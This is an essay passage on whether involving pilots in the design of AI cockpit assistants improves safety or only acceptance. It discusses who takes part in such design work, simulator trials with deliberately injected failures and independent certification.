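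One of the systems they reviewed helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The system tracks the pilot's eyes and highlights the instruments that need attention. The pilot can turn it on or off at any time.

The review raised 27 issues. In response, the team refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on. They also considered how to help the pilot keep an overview and whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts. Five pilots had taken part in the first simulator trial. The feedback was that the red highlighting was too strong and that a voice should back it up. The developers added the voice, and 12 pilots took part in the second trial.

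Pilots had more influence in this project than in most. The product owner, who normally decides what a team builds next, was a pilot, and pilots who had used the assistant helped look for ways it could fail. But the assistant is meant for single-pilot flying, and most pilots surveyed by Kranich and colleagues rejected reduced crews, so a pilot could help improve the design while most colleagues still opposed its purpose. Many of the questions about training and staffing had to wait because the design was at too early a stage, although Kirwan warns that staffing can be a "deal-breaker" and is worth considering early.

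Kirwan reports that the design teams found the reviews useful, but this is the teams' own opinion and doesn't show that pilots flew better afterwards.

### Does participation improve safety or only acceptance?

The broadest evidence comes from ordinary computer systems. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined the results of 82 studies and found small to moderate benefits, which were larger for attitudes and use than for productivity. Bano and Zowghi (2015) reviewed 87 studies of user involvement and system success. Involvement helped in 52 of them, did harm in 12, and had unclear results in 23.

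These reviews provide little evidence about safety, because a business program can succeed by satisfying its users. Participation may also raise acceptance without improving the design. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust it, even slightly. Pilots might likewise accept an assistant more readily because they had helped choose its colours.

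A manufacturer could separate the two effects by having two teams build the same assistant, one with pilots and one without, and comparing the errors of crews who had worked with neither team. None of the cockpit projects described here did this, so the evidence that participation makes flying safer consists of plausible examples.

The F-16's ground-avoidance system is the best of these examples, because test pilots' anxiety ratings helped determine how late it should begin a rescue. Nobody knows how many of its successful rescues depended on those ratings. The project also shows the limits of asking pilots what they want, since the full override they insisted on proved risky in tests.

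AdaptiveCoPilot is a less encouraging example. Wen and colleagues first worked with three pilots to find out where the workload was heaviest and what kind of guidance would suit it. Pilots liked the resulting system but still made more errors with it than with the checklist alone.

Pilots' preferences are still of some use in design. Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring Usability*, found that people tend to prefer the systems they perform better with, though with many exceptions. In a cockpit, for example, crews might like a quiet display but miss a warning on it.

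### Which pilots take part?

The pilots who join design projects are rarely typical. Test pilots are good at explaining faults and are used to unfinished equipment. A line pilot on the fourth flight of the day is more likely to reveal what happens when a tired person uses the system in a hurry. Designers need both, but manufacturers can find test pilots more easily because they often employ them.

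All 18 pilots in the trial of IPAS on normal flights were men, 17 were German and 12 were in their thirties. Most were first officers, so few were captains, who have the final say. Most respondents to EASA's survey, by contrast, were senior. The absence of women in the trial could easily be chance. If one airline pilot in 20 is a woman, roughly the worldwide share, a random group of 18 would include no women about 40% of the time. But a voice assistant that works for German men may misunderstand other voices and accents.

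Volunteers are also likely to be more interested in AI than their colleagues. The pilots in the trial rated their attitude to AI at 6.8 out of 10 on average. Ternus balanced the two groups by age and attitude, which made the comparison fairer but could not include sceptics who hadn't volunteered. Sceptics may notice different problems, and they will have to fly with the system too. Airlines could help by selecting participants at random, as in Haslbeck and Hoermann's tests of pilots, and giving them paid time off from flying.

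Unions can speak for pilots who would never volunteer, and they have a mandate that individual test participants lack. But they also negotiate over jobs and pay, so a union's agreement isn't a technical assessment. Pilots employed by the manufacturer know the system in detail but have a reason to want it to succeed. A pilot who has spent two years on a project already knows what the arrows on the display mean and can't show whether a newcomer would misread them, so each new version needs some pilots who have never seen it.

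Pilots seem to have had no part in some design discussions. At a management meeting of the JARVIS project, Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues gave 20 managers, engineers and other specialists 25 minutes to list their difficulties in designing AI that works with people. One question that emerged was whether an AI should be a teammate or simply a tool. The researchers wanted the developers' view, and JARVIS also tested its cockpit assistant with pilots. But the choice between teammate and tool concerns the system's purpose, which is hard to change by the time pilots try it in a simulator.

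### Checks that don't depend on pilots' approval

Simulator trials with deliberate failures can show whether a design that pilots like also works when something goes wrong. Researchers might make the AI assistant recommend a closed runway, freeze without warning or use old weather data. They would record how many crews noticed, how long it took and whether they landed safely. A comparison group should fly the same scenarios without the assistant, and crews should not know which flights contain a failure.

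Such trials need more pilots than most design studies have. If one pilot in ten would miss a certain fault, a trial with seven pilots has a 48% chance of including none who would miss it. It takes 29 pilots to reduce that chance below 5%. The HAIKU pilots noticed errors in the assistants' data, but these were faults in the prototypes, and the pilots knew they were testing unfinished systems.

Independent certification is a further safeguard, because designers and the pilots who helped them may both want the system to succeed. European rules require cockpit controls and displays to suit their users in normal flight, in emergencies and when equipment has partly failed. A regulator can reject a display that every pilot on the project liked. But regulators can rely too much on a manufacturer's assumptions, as happened when the original MCAS was certified. They should therefore ask for test results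 from crews who had no part in the design and did not know which failure was coming.
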